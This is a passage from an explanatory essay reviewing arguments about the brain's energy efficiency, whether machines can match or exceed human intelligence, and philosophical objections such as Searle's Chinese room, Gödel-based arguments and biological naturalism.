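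William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided the energy differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They treated each neuron as making an estimate from its inputs and conveying it in the time between one spike and the next. In their accounting, computation included the energy needed to reverse the ion flows that those inputs cause, while communication included spikes, the upkeep of axons and the recycling of the packets that hold glutamate. By this measure, computation in the cortex uses at most a fifth of a watt, and communication uses 35 times as much.

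The ratio depends on what counts as computation, and it would be much lower if that included sending a result to thousands of other cells. Better evidence that the brain uses energy efficiently is that Levy and Calvert could predict one of its features from its energy use. They calculated how much information a neuron handles per joule as they varied the average number of its synapses that successfully pass on a signal. Information per joule was highest at about 2,000 synapses, close to the number they derived from measurements.

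In the commentary *Brain power* (2021), the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian pointed out that the brain uses ten times as much energy per gram as muscle, yet runs on about 20 watts, while the computer he was typing on needed 80. This comparison is weak evidence about design, because brains and computers do different jobs. But the commentary also reviews work that traces many features of the brain, including its codes, its wiring and the thickness of its nerve fibres, to the need to save energy. It highlights Levy and Calvert's estimate that the cortex uses 27 per cent of its power to grow synapses. Balasubramanian takes this to mean that more than a quarter of the brain's energy use supports continued learning.

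### Savings in wiring and synapses

Long connections take up space and energy, so the brain has few of them. *Making BREAD* describes neurons as connecting densely to their neighbours and sparsely to distant regions. Even so, any two neurons are only a few connections apart. The brain's wiring is also shorter because it is packed into three dimensions, while most chips are nearly flat. The long fibres make up about half the brain but use less energy than the grey matter, because they have few of the channels that let ions in.

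The brain's wiring is longer than the possible minimum. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) describes a core of heavily connected hubs and argues that brains balance saving energy and materials against resisting noise and being flexible enough to adapt. A brain with the least possible wiring would probably be less resistant to noise and less able to adapt.

Noise also limits how thin axons can be. Thinner axons would save space and energy, but the channels in their membranes open and close at random. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, axons are already almost as thin as they can be before those random openings set off too many false signals.

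The clearest sign that evolution has optimised the brain for energy efficiency comes from individual synapses. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* recounts experiments on the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A larger electrical response in the receiving cell would have carried more information, but both larger and smaller responses carried less information per unit of energy than the natural one. The same research group then found the same pattern in the synapses that carry signals on to the cortex.

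These experiments support the claim that the brain is the best design for the power it uses, but they count against the claim that it is the best possible design. If synapses transmit less information to save energy, a system with energy to spare could do better by transmitting more. The neuroscientists who calculate these energy budgets don't dispute this. They use the brain's energy needs to explain why it has the features it does, and say little about what other machines could achieve.

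### Why slowness can be efficient

The engineer Jacob Cannell makes the stronger claim in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a radius of about 10 centimetres and about 10 billion moments of experience to learn from. Others use a figure of 20 watts, but the difference doesn't affect his reasoning. "Conventional" excludes quantum computers, superconducting circuits and other exotic hardware.

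Speed seems to be the brain's weakest point, since its neurons fire about a million times more slowly than a computer's clock ticks. Cannell thinks the slowness is itself a way of saving energy. His reasoning starts from the fact that every operation uses some energy, so a machine's power is roughly

$$P = E \times M \times f$$

where *E* is the energy per operation, *M* the number of stored weights in use and *f* the number of times a second the machine uses each one. If power and the energy per operation are fixed, a machine can have more weights only by using each of them less often.

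The brain has around 200 trillion synapses, and by Cannell's estimate each is active about once every two seconds, which makes 100 trillion operations a second. A machine limited to the same number of operations that used each weight a billion times a second could use only 100,000 weights, compared with the 175 billion in GPT-3.

A fast machine could store its weights away from the processor and fetch them as needed, but this would use a lot of energy. Cannell calculates that moving a brain's worth of weights to a processor from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel, which are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights.

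Cannell uses the example of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. He estimates that one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the network. About 1,000 GPUs together could store it and would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies at once, but each copy would use far more energy than a brain because the chips would have to move so much data.

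This shows that a machine can exchange speed for memory, but not that memory is the better choice. Cannell's argument for memory is that a learner has to store at least a compressed record of its experience. He counts a life as about 10 billion moments of a fifth of a second each. If the compressed input from the eyes is about 100,000 bits per moment, a lifetime adds up to about 10^15 bits. The brain's 200 trillion synapses, at about 5 bits each, can store the same amount. Cannell doubts that this is a coincidence, and notes that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved large brains along with long lives.

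The match is weaker than it looks. People forget most of what they see, and by the estimate Bostrom cites, an adult remembers about a billion bits, a million times less. Some of the difference may be skills, such as recognising objects, that people can't report as memories. Still, if the brain keeps only a small part of its experience, the need to store all of it can't explain the brain's size. There is much better support for the more modest claim that a learner with more weights can learn more, because artificial networks have also improved as engineers made them larger.

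Running a brain-like machine faster would take proportionally more power. Cannell estimates that a thousandfold speed-up would need about 10 kilowatts and a millionfold speed-up about 10 megawatts. At the brain's size, the faster machine would become hotter than the surface of the sun, while the slower one would produce heat about as intensely as GPUs that engineers already cool. An animal could never produce 10 kilowatts, but the 200-megawatt data centre in Legg's comparison could supply 20,000 such machines. By Cannell's figures, an artificial brain could think about a thousand times as fast as a person. He claims that no other conventional design would think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock speed.

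Cannell supports this claim by noting that the brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps in anything it does in under a second, a limit that Bostrom treats as a handicap. Cannell takes it as a sign that the brain has found nearly the shortest route to an answer, so a different design would have few steps left to cut. He limits the point to tasks that mattered during evolution, such as vision, and concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. It is harder to say whether science and programming belong with vision or with multiplication.

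Cannell also calculates that the brain is near the physical limits of energy efficiency, though Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy. The tradeoff between speed and memory holds either way, because it applies to any machine with a fixed power supply that uses a fixed amount of energy per operation.

### Mortal computation

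Hinton's case for digital machines depends on how they differ from analog ones. Engineers run the transistors in a digital chip at voltages high enough to make each one clearly on or off. This uses a lot of energy, but it lets the same program give exactly the same results on any suitable machine. Hinton calls what such a machine learns immortal because the weights can outlast the hardware.

An analog machine can let physics do the arithmetic. If an input is a voltage *V* and a weight is a conductance *g*, which measures how easily a component lets current through, then the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet in one wire add together, so the wire carries

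$$I = \sum_i g_i V_i$$

This is the weighted sum central to a neural network. The machine computes it without using multiplier circuits or fetching the weights, because each weight is a physical property of the component.

The drawback of analog hardware is that no two devices are exactly alike, so a network adjusts its weights to suit the peculiarities of the one it learns on. The network's knowledge is therefore lost when that device fails, as a brain's is when it dies. Hinton has called this "mortal computation" since 2022.

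Mortal computation also makes learning harder. The standard training method, backpropagation, starts from the error in a network's answer and works backwards through its layers to find how much each weight contributed. This requires an accurate description of what every layer did, which nobody has when the device's physical peculiarities are unknown. Hinton proposed a method that avoids the problem by training each layer separately, but in his small tests it learned more slowly than backpropagation and did somewhat worse on new examples.

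A mortal machine has to pass on what it has learned by teaching. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's answers. Answers that include the teacher's uncertainty are especially useful. If the teacher rates a picture as 90 per cent likely to be a van, 9 per cent likely to be a truck and almost certainly not a carrot, the student also learns which things look alike. Distillation works between machines with different hardware, but it is much slower than copying weights.

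Weight sharing was one reason Hinton changed his mind about brain-like machines. Another was his suspicion that backpropagation is a better learning method than whatever the brain uses, because chatbots had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain and still held far more factual knowledge than any person. The comparison is unfair to the brain, since chatbots were trained on far more text than anyone could read, and a brain also uses its synapses to see, move and deal with other people. But it suggests that a network can store a great deal of knowledge in relatively few connections.

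Hinton thinks the brain is a good design for a machine with a small energy supply, and that digital machines are better wherever energy is cheap. A robot that has to carry its own battery might do better with analog chips, while a company that trains one model and runs millions of copies has a strong reason to pay for digital ones. Engineers might also combine the two by training a network digitally and then adjusting its weights to suit each analog chip. Most of the knowledge could still be copied, but whatever a chip learned afterwards would be hard to transfer.

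### What would follow if the view is right

Cannell infers from the brain's efficiency that efficient machines should come to resemble brains, with memory and processing in the same place, and should learn from experience roughly as children do. He adds that neuroscience and psychology would then be more useful for making AI safe than abstract philosophy and mathematics.

Computer vision offers some support for this view. Networks that learn from natural images, with connections limited to small patches as in the brain, usually develop early layers that respond to much the same features as the first visual area of the cortex. This is evidence that two very different processes can reach the same solution. The two are not fully independent, though, because people designed neural networks with the brain in mind. Engineers also still borrow from the brain to save energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities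 mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial neurons branches that process signals before passing them on, so less data has to move.

The resemblance has limits. Many vision networks reuse one set of weights across the whole image, which saves memory and speeds up learning. Cannell acknowledges that this is difficult or impossible for a brain, because each synapse stores its own weight. Digital machines can also copy their weights, and Hinton's argument gives their owners a reason to keep that ability even if giving it up would make the machines more efficient.

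Cannell also predicts that progress beyond human level will be gradual. If practical hardware could be a million times more efficient than the brain, chips could still improve a millionfold after machines first matched people. That would take perhaps two decades at the ordinary rate of progress, and might take much less if AI systems helped to design the chips. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers would have made most of the possible improvements by the time they matched it, leaving little room for a sudden jump.

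This reasoning is about efficiency, but machines can also improve in other ways. Cannell's essay leaves out the methods people learn for doing science or designing algorithms, which he thinks are still changing quickly. Better methods could make a machine more capable on the same hardware. Its owners could also add more hardware, which isn't possible for an animal.

Cannell expects the number of artificial minds to grow enormously. He estimated that, if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month for about $1 million. Those GPUs could then run 1,000 artificial minds, each using less than a kilowatt, so the world could support billions of them without a dramatic increase in its power supply. If brain-like hardware later cut the requirement to 10 watts, he thinks there could be as many as a trillion.

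## The view that living cells do something machines cannot

Cannell forecasts a trillion artificial minds on the assumption that a machine with enough memory and computing power can do what a brain does. Some philosophers, physicists and biologists argue instead that living tissue does something no computer program can reproduce, in which case better hardware would never be enough.

They disagree about what living cells do that machines cannot. Some think it is a kind of problem-solving, which would limit the intelligence of machines. Others think it is consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as feeling pain or seeing red. Observers can test whether a system solves problems, but they have no agreed test for whether it feels anything. An argument that machines cannot be conscious, like Marcus's objection to treating AI systems as beings, leaves open how capable machines could become.

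### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story described a man who found his hamburger burned to a crisp and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle disputed this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

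Searle imagined himself alone in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. He follows the rules to match incoming symbols by their shapes and send other symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concluded that it understands nothing either.

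Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, making him the whole system, and would still understand no Chinese. But the system might still understand Chinese even if he does not. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version in which the symbols Searle produces control a robot. If somebody asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might answer that it saw an old friend. If they telephoned Searle and asked him in English, he would complain that he saw only the walls of his room. The two answers seem to come from different minds, although one man's work produces both. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made the related point that no single neuron understands English, but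 the whole brain does.

Searle also considered a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagined replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system gives the right answers, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever its physical and chemical processes do to produce understanding. He compared it to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet.

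This comparison works only if understanding depends on a particular material, as the wetness of rain depends on water. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a simulated calculator adds numbers. It does, because addition depends only on carrying out the right steps. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such a property an organisational invariant and argues that a simulation of it is the real thing.

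Simulated problem-solving is real problem-solving, just as simulated addition is real addition. A valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician wrote it, and people can build a sound bridge that a simulated engineer designed. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether the same is true of understanding and experience.

Searle conceded most of this about ability. He wrote, "My desk adding machine has calculating capacities, but no intentionality," where intentionality is the way a thought is about something. His Chinese room thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. He also did not think that only living cells could have minds. He wrote that Martians might think with brains made of a different material, and he compared the question to whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. Fisher and Severini therefore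 overstate his position when they say he believed that something about biology probably makes non-biological intelligence impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a puzzle about how understanding could have evolved if Searle is right. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could not have favoured understanding if a creature without it could behave in exactly the same way. Searle might answer that understanding is a by-product of how neurons happen to produce intelligent behaviour. That would explain why humans have it, but a machine might still produce the same behaviour in another way.

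### Biological naturalism

More recently, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but becomes more plausible as AI systems become more like brains or living things.

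Other researchers question whether life has anything that machines must lack. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers Seth's view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might build them into a machine. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that convincing limits on what could support consciousness are very unlikely.

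Seth asks whether AI systems could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious", treating intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. If he is right, a system could write software and make scientific discoveries better than any person without feeling anything. His view would imply a limit on machines' abilities only if some problems required consciousness to solve.

People with blindsight provide some evidence that consciousness matters for ability in humans. Damage to the first visual area of the cortex leaves them unable to see part of the scene. When researchers press them to guess, some can point to objects there far more accurately than chance, yet they seldom use the information unprompted. In humans, conscious sight seems to go together with flexible use of visual information. That doesn't show that a machine needs experience to use information flexibly, because human brains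 may have evolved to handle experience and flexible use in the same circuits.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields about computers with subjective experience. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that such computers are possible in principle, and participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to have the capacity for experience. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found the idea plausible. Most participants (89 per cent) thought conscious computers were unlikely to arrive before human-level AI, so most evidently did not think that a machine needs experience to match people at mental tasks.

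### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Unlike Searle and Seth, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can do something computers can't. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he based his argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

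The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check any proof. For any formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, *G*, which amounts to the claim that *F* cannot prove *G*. If *F* proved *G*, it could also check that proof and so prove that *G* was false, which would be a contradiction. So if *F* is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it cannot prove *G*, and *G* is true because that is what it claims.

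Lucas imagined someone claiming that his mind worked like a particular computer. Everything the computer can prove about arithmetic forms a formal system, which has its own sentence *G*. The computer can't prove *G*, but Lucas can see that it is true, so his mind can't be that computer. The same reasoning applies to any other computer. Penrose concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians don't discover truths by following any procedure they could know to be reliable.

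The standard objection is that nobody can simply see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional

$$\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

where Con(*F*) is the claim that *F* is consistent. The computer can prove this conditional too. To go further and assert *G*, Lucas has to know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas would beat the computer only if he could tell whether any system matching his own mind was consistent.

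Human mathematicians have a poor record of judging consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic, and believed it was sound. In 1902, while his second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from the system's axioms. People's everyday beliefs contradict each other far more often. If people are inconsistent reasoners, a machine that modelled them would be inconsistent too, and Gödel's theorem would not restrict what it could prove.

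Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish after doing so. But a computer can also check and correct its work. Mathematicians might be following a reliable procedure that is too complicated for them to write down, let alone prove reliable, and Gödel's theorem does not rule this out. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had already pointed out in a 1947 lecture that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

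Penrose also needed a physical process in the brain that no computer could calculate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed quantum effects in microtubules, the tiny tubes that give cells their structure, together with a future theory of quantum gravity. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these quantum states would collapse within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, far too quickly to influence a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the figure as 10 to 100 millionths of a second, still shorter than a spike. No experiment has found a process in the brain that a computer couldn't calculate. Finding one would show that ordinary computers can't match the brain, but engineers might still be able to build a different kind of machine that used the same process.

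### New uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology that algorithms are fundamentally limited because they cannot keep finding new affordances, as organisms do. An affordance is something that an object or situation allows a creature to do, given the creature's body and goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but a person can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape off putty. They argue that nobody could list all the possible uses of a screwdriver, and that no rule leads from the known uses to the next one.

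They think an algorithm can work only with the possibilities its designers built into it. But an organism has to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own, and it can notice new ways for things in its surroundings to serve those goals. They conclude that the kind of algorithms used in current AI research can't produce general intelligence.

The claim about lists may well be true, but finding a new use doesn't require a list. People don't have a list of uses for a screwdriver either. Someone who wants a door to stay open tries things, or imagines trying them, until something works. A machine can search in the same way if it can describe actions at a low enough level. A robot with 20 joints that can each take 100 positions has 10^40 possible postures. Some sequences of those postures would wedge a door open with a screwdriver, even though no programmer entered "doorstop" as a use.

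The difficulty is finding a good sequence among so many, which depends on how efficiently the machine searches. People are often much better at this than existing robots. Their advantage could come from long experience of the physical world, which a machine might also acquire.

An algorithm has already found a use that its designers had not thought of. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a program that searched for ways of connecting transistors on a circuit board to produce an oscillating signal. One successful circuit used the tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, instead of generating the signal itself. The program had, in effect, found a new sense organ. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that the physical board supplied the novelty and that people chose the goal. The first reply applies equally to animals, whose new behaviour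 also depends on the physical world, so it would limit only programs that have no contact with that world.

The reply about goals is fairer, because machines today mostly pursue goals that people give them. But achieving goals and choosing them are different abilities. A system that could find an original solution to any problem people gave it would be extremely intelligent in the ordinary sense, even if it never chose a problem for itself.

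### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that engineers can't build a computer with human-like intelligence. Computers can only run mathematical models, they say, so such a computer would need an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence. They think nobody can produce that model because the human mind and brain form a complex system.

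Landgrebe and Smith call the brain a complex system, meaning that its parts and the ways they interact change over time, energy constantly flows through it from outside, and each event depends on its context and history. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the solar system follows stable laws, but the past behaviour of a complex system is an unreliable sample of its future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine trained on past conversations therefore can't master conversation, in which people change the subject, invent expressions and refer to shared memories.

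Much of this description of the brain is widely accepted. The weak step is inferring that, because nobody can model the brain adequately, nobody can build something equally intelligent. Evolution produced brains without modelling them. Engineers who train a neural network don't begin with a theory of the task but adjust billions of weights until the network does it well. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, which fits its training data and fails when the world changes. But people also learn from the past and often fail in unfamiliar circumstances, and a machine that keeps learning can adapt as they do. The conversational ability of recent language models is further evidence against the claim that machines cannot equal human intelligence.

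Landgrebe and Smith also set a stricter standard for an adequate model than intelligence requires. Small errors in a weather model grow until, after about two weeks, it can't predict whether rain will fall on a given day, but it still produces realistic weather, with fronts, storms and clear spells. A simulated brain would likewise soon diverge from the person it copied. Identical twins also make different choices, and this doesn't make either of them less intelligent. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a computer could predict one person's life than to doubt that it could be as clever as that person.

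### Simulating a whole brain

The main argument that machines can match the brain starts from physics:

1. The brain is a physical system, and physical processes in it produce everything a person says and does.
2. A computer can calculate those processes as accurately as intelligent behaviour requires.
3. A computer that did so, with suitable connections to sense organs and a body, would solve problems as well as the person.
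4. A computer could therefore be as intelligent as a person.

Anyone who thinks a non-physical soul does the thinking has to deny the first premise. Searle can accept the whole argument, because it is about ability, and deny only that such a computer would understand anything. Penrose has to deny the second premise, as does anyone else who thinks the brain's advantage lies in what it can do.

Even if brains follow physical laws, the second premise could be false. People sometimes support it with the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. But the brain might contain basic operations that aren't calculations of that kind, as the philosopher Jack Copeland points out in work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

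One possible example is true randomness, which an ordinary program can only imitate. Engineers can supply it by connecting the computer to a device that measures a random physical process. Another possible example is infinite precision. In 1994, the mathematicians Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that some neural networks could do things no Turing machine can if their weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits. A real synapse is far too noisy for that. Cannell estimates that each synapse stores about 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 levels. The chemistry and electricity of neurons otherwise follow equations that computers already solve approximately. The second premise remains an assumption about nature, but nobody has found a clear exception to it.

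The argument shows only what is possible. A simulation of every molecule in a brain would meet the second premise but be far beyond any computer people could build. The argument's practical importance depends on how much detail a simulation can leave out, and progress in brain emulation is one way to find out.

### Replacing neurons one by one

In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn put a different argument to Searle, in which surgeons replace one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one at a time. If no single replacement changes the person's behaviour, the person will still behave in the same way when the whole brain consists of chips.

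Pylyshyn thought Searle would have to say that the person kept speaking normally but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case, in which surgeons replace the failing neurons of a patient called Otto with artificial ones that release the same chemical signals. Searle controls them by radio from the Chinese room. Otto would not report any change, because doing so would itself be a change in behaviour. Chalmers argues that it is implausible for experience to fade during such a process while the person goes on sincerely describing it. A critic who insists that it would fade must accept that people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

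The argument is simpler for ability. If every chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, the muscles receive the same commands, and the person can still do mathematics, plan a journey or tell a joke. A critic who thinks that machines can't match human problem-solving must deny that such chips are possible.

Seth's work suggests one reason to deny that chips could replace neurons without impairing the brain. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth's position is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would also have to simulate metabolism. Neurons respond to oxygen, sugar and hormones, and they release chemicals that affect their neighbours and nearby blood vessels. A chip that handled only spikes would do none of this, and after enough replacements the brain might work badly or stop working.

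That makes the replacement harder to build, but engineers could in principle build one that also detected and released the relevant chemicals. To rule this out, a critic would have to identify an effect of living cells that matters for thinking and that no artificial device could reproduce, and nobody has done so. The replacement would not have to be perfect, since people can still think when they have a fever, drink coffee or lose neurons with age.

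Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine could equal a person. A brain of chips that copied neurons exactly would think at the same speed and make the same mistakes. It would become more capable only if engineers then used the advantages of digital hardware, for example by running the chips faster.

### How hard it is to imitate one neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much computation one kind of neuron carries out. They began with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat cortex that included its branching dendrites and membrane channels. They fed the model many patterns of input and recorded its response at each millisecond, then trained artificial neural networks of different sizes to predict the response from the input.

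A network needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of the single cell. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that let in much more current when the voltage around them is already high. They allow several signals that arrive close together on one branch to have a much larger effect than the same signals spread across the cell. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. A model neuron that only adds up its weighted inputs therefore leaves out a lot of what a real neuron does.

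The finding suggests that imitating the brain in detail would take a great deal of computing power and energy. By a rough count, a network of the size used in the study performs about 10 million operations for each simulated millisecond, or 10^10 a second. If each of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain needed that many, the total would be nearly 10^21 FLOP/s, about 500 times what the Frontier supercomputer can do. On hardware as efficient as Frontier's, that would take about 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors.

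This is a large requirement, but it doesn't show that imitation is impossible. The networks predicted the cell's responses well, even to kinds of input that differed greatly from their training data. But the cell they imitated was itself a simulation, so a computer was already reproducing its behaviour before the experiment began. Any property of living neurons that the original model left out would also be missing from the test, so the result can't refute someone who believes such a property exists.

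The amount of computation needed also depends on the method. Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed an artificial neuron with a slowly fading memory that matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier network needed millions. If each number took one operation per millisecond, the whole brain would need just under 10^18 FLOP/s, about half of Frontier's speed. That is still above the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered plausibly sufficient for human performance. Carlsmith's range is based on the assumption that a computer can match what the brain achieves without reproducing each neuron's response millisecond by millisecond.

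## The view that no mind could be much smarter than a human

Even if a computer can do everything a brain does, it might not be able to do much more. Four thinkers reach similar conclusions for very different reasons. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that any mind could. François Chollet thinks intelligence is tied to the surroundings in which it develops, and that those surroundings limit progress more than brainpower does. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a quantity that can keep rising. The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle thinks intelligence approaches an upper limit, and that current AI is nearing it.

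### Whether people can explain everything

Deutsch, who works at Oxford and founded the theory of quantum computing, has no doubt that machines could be as intelligent as people. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he relies on the same premise as the argument from simulating a whole brain, that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object. For the same reason, a laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, only more slowly, as long as the program fits in the laptop's memory.

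Most people who accept that argument think machines could go further than brains, but Deutsch thinks universality also sets a maximum. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he argued that no machine can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can't. He thinks the brain can also run any program, so minds can differ only in speed and memory. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that people could close both gaps, because any technology that made a machine think faster could also speed up human thought.

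Rees thinks some ideas might still be impossible for people to grasp, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and that aliens might understand such ideas. Deutsch answers that if the aliens' brains have a special part for these ideas, that part can only be another computer, and a device that sent the same signals could do the same job in a human brain. He even guesses that an ape could have a human intellect if someone changed its neurons precisely enough.

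By Deutsch's reasoning, an ape's brain can run programs too, yet apes don't discover physics, which shows how much depends on software. He thinks the human program differs because it can create new explanations without limit, whereas a cat that learns to jump on a door handle is using knowledge that its genes already supplied. But the universality of computation doesn't show that the human program has this power. Another program might find explanations that the human one would never reach unless somebody rewired the brain.

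Patel asked whether everyone could explain everything that the cleverest people can. He pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, at which people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, such people lack knowledge or interest, not ability. He compared them with a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

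Patel then cited the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, which correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait that leads different parents to treat them alike. Genes that affect the brain are a simpler explanation, since nobody has identified such a trait. Even if genes explain the correlation, Deutsch's main claim could still be true, because people who inherited slower brains or smaller memories might eventually reach the same explanations as others.

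Memory is a harder problem for Deutsch. A comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. A finite brain can't hold a theory too large for its memory, so a limit on how much it can store also limits what kinds of things it can understand. People can extend their memories by writing things down, but another comment on the post argues that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together, much as critics of Searle's Chinese room say that the whole system understands Chinese.

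Mathematicians already have proofs that no brain could hold. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to prove that nobody can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving one colour to three numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and someone who read 24 characters a second without sleeping would need more than 250,000 years to finish it. Deutsch could answer that people understand the method and the program that checked the proof, and that this is explanation enough. But the proof contains no short explanation of why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

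Even if Deutsch is right that all minds have the same range, speed and memory matter a great deal for achieving goals. A machine that did in a day what takes a person three years would be far more intelligent in the ordinary sense, and so would a person who used the same hardware to keep up. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect today's humans to remain the most intelligent systems on Earth.

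### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, made a similar claim on a podcast, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

LeCun thinks people are specialists who only feel general. He gives the example of chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with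 brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Whatever a brain could do with unlimited time and memory, a real one can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

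To learn a rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no for every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts, a person would have to memorise 2^50 answers, or about 1.1 × 10^15. That is roughly as many bits as all the synapses in a brain can store, by Cannell's estimate. Machines face the same difficulty, since one with a million times as much memory could learn such a rule for only about 70 facts. Any mind can learn complicated rules only if they contain patterns that make them much shorter to describe.

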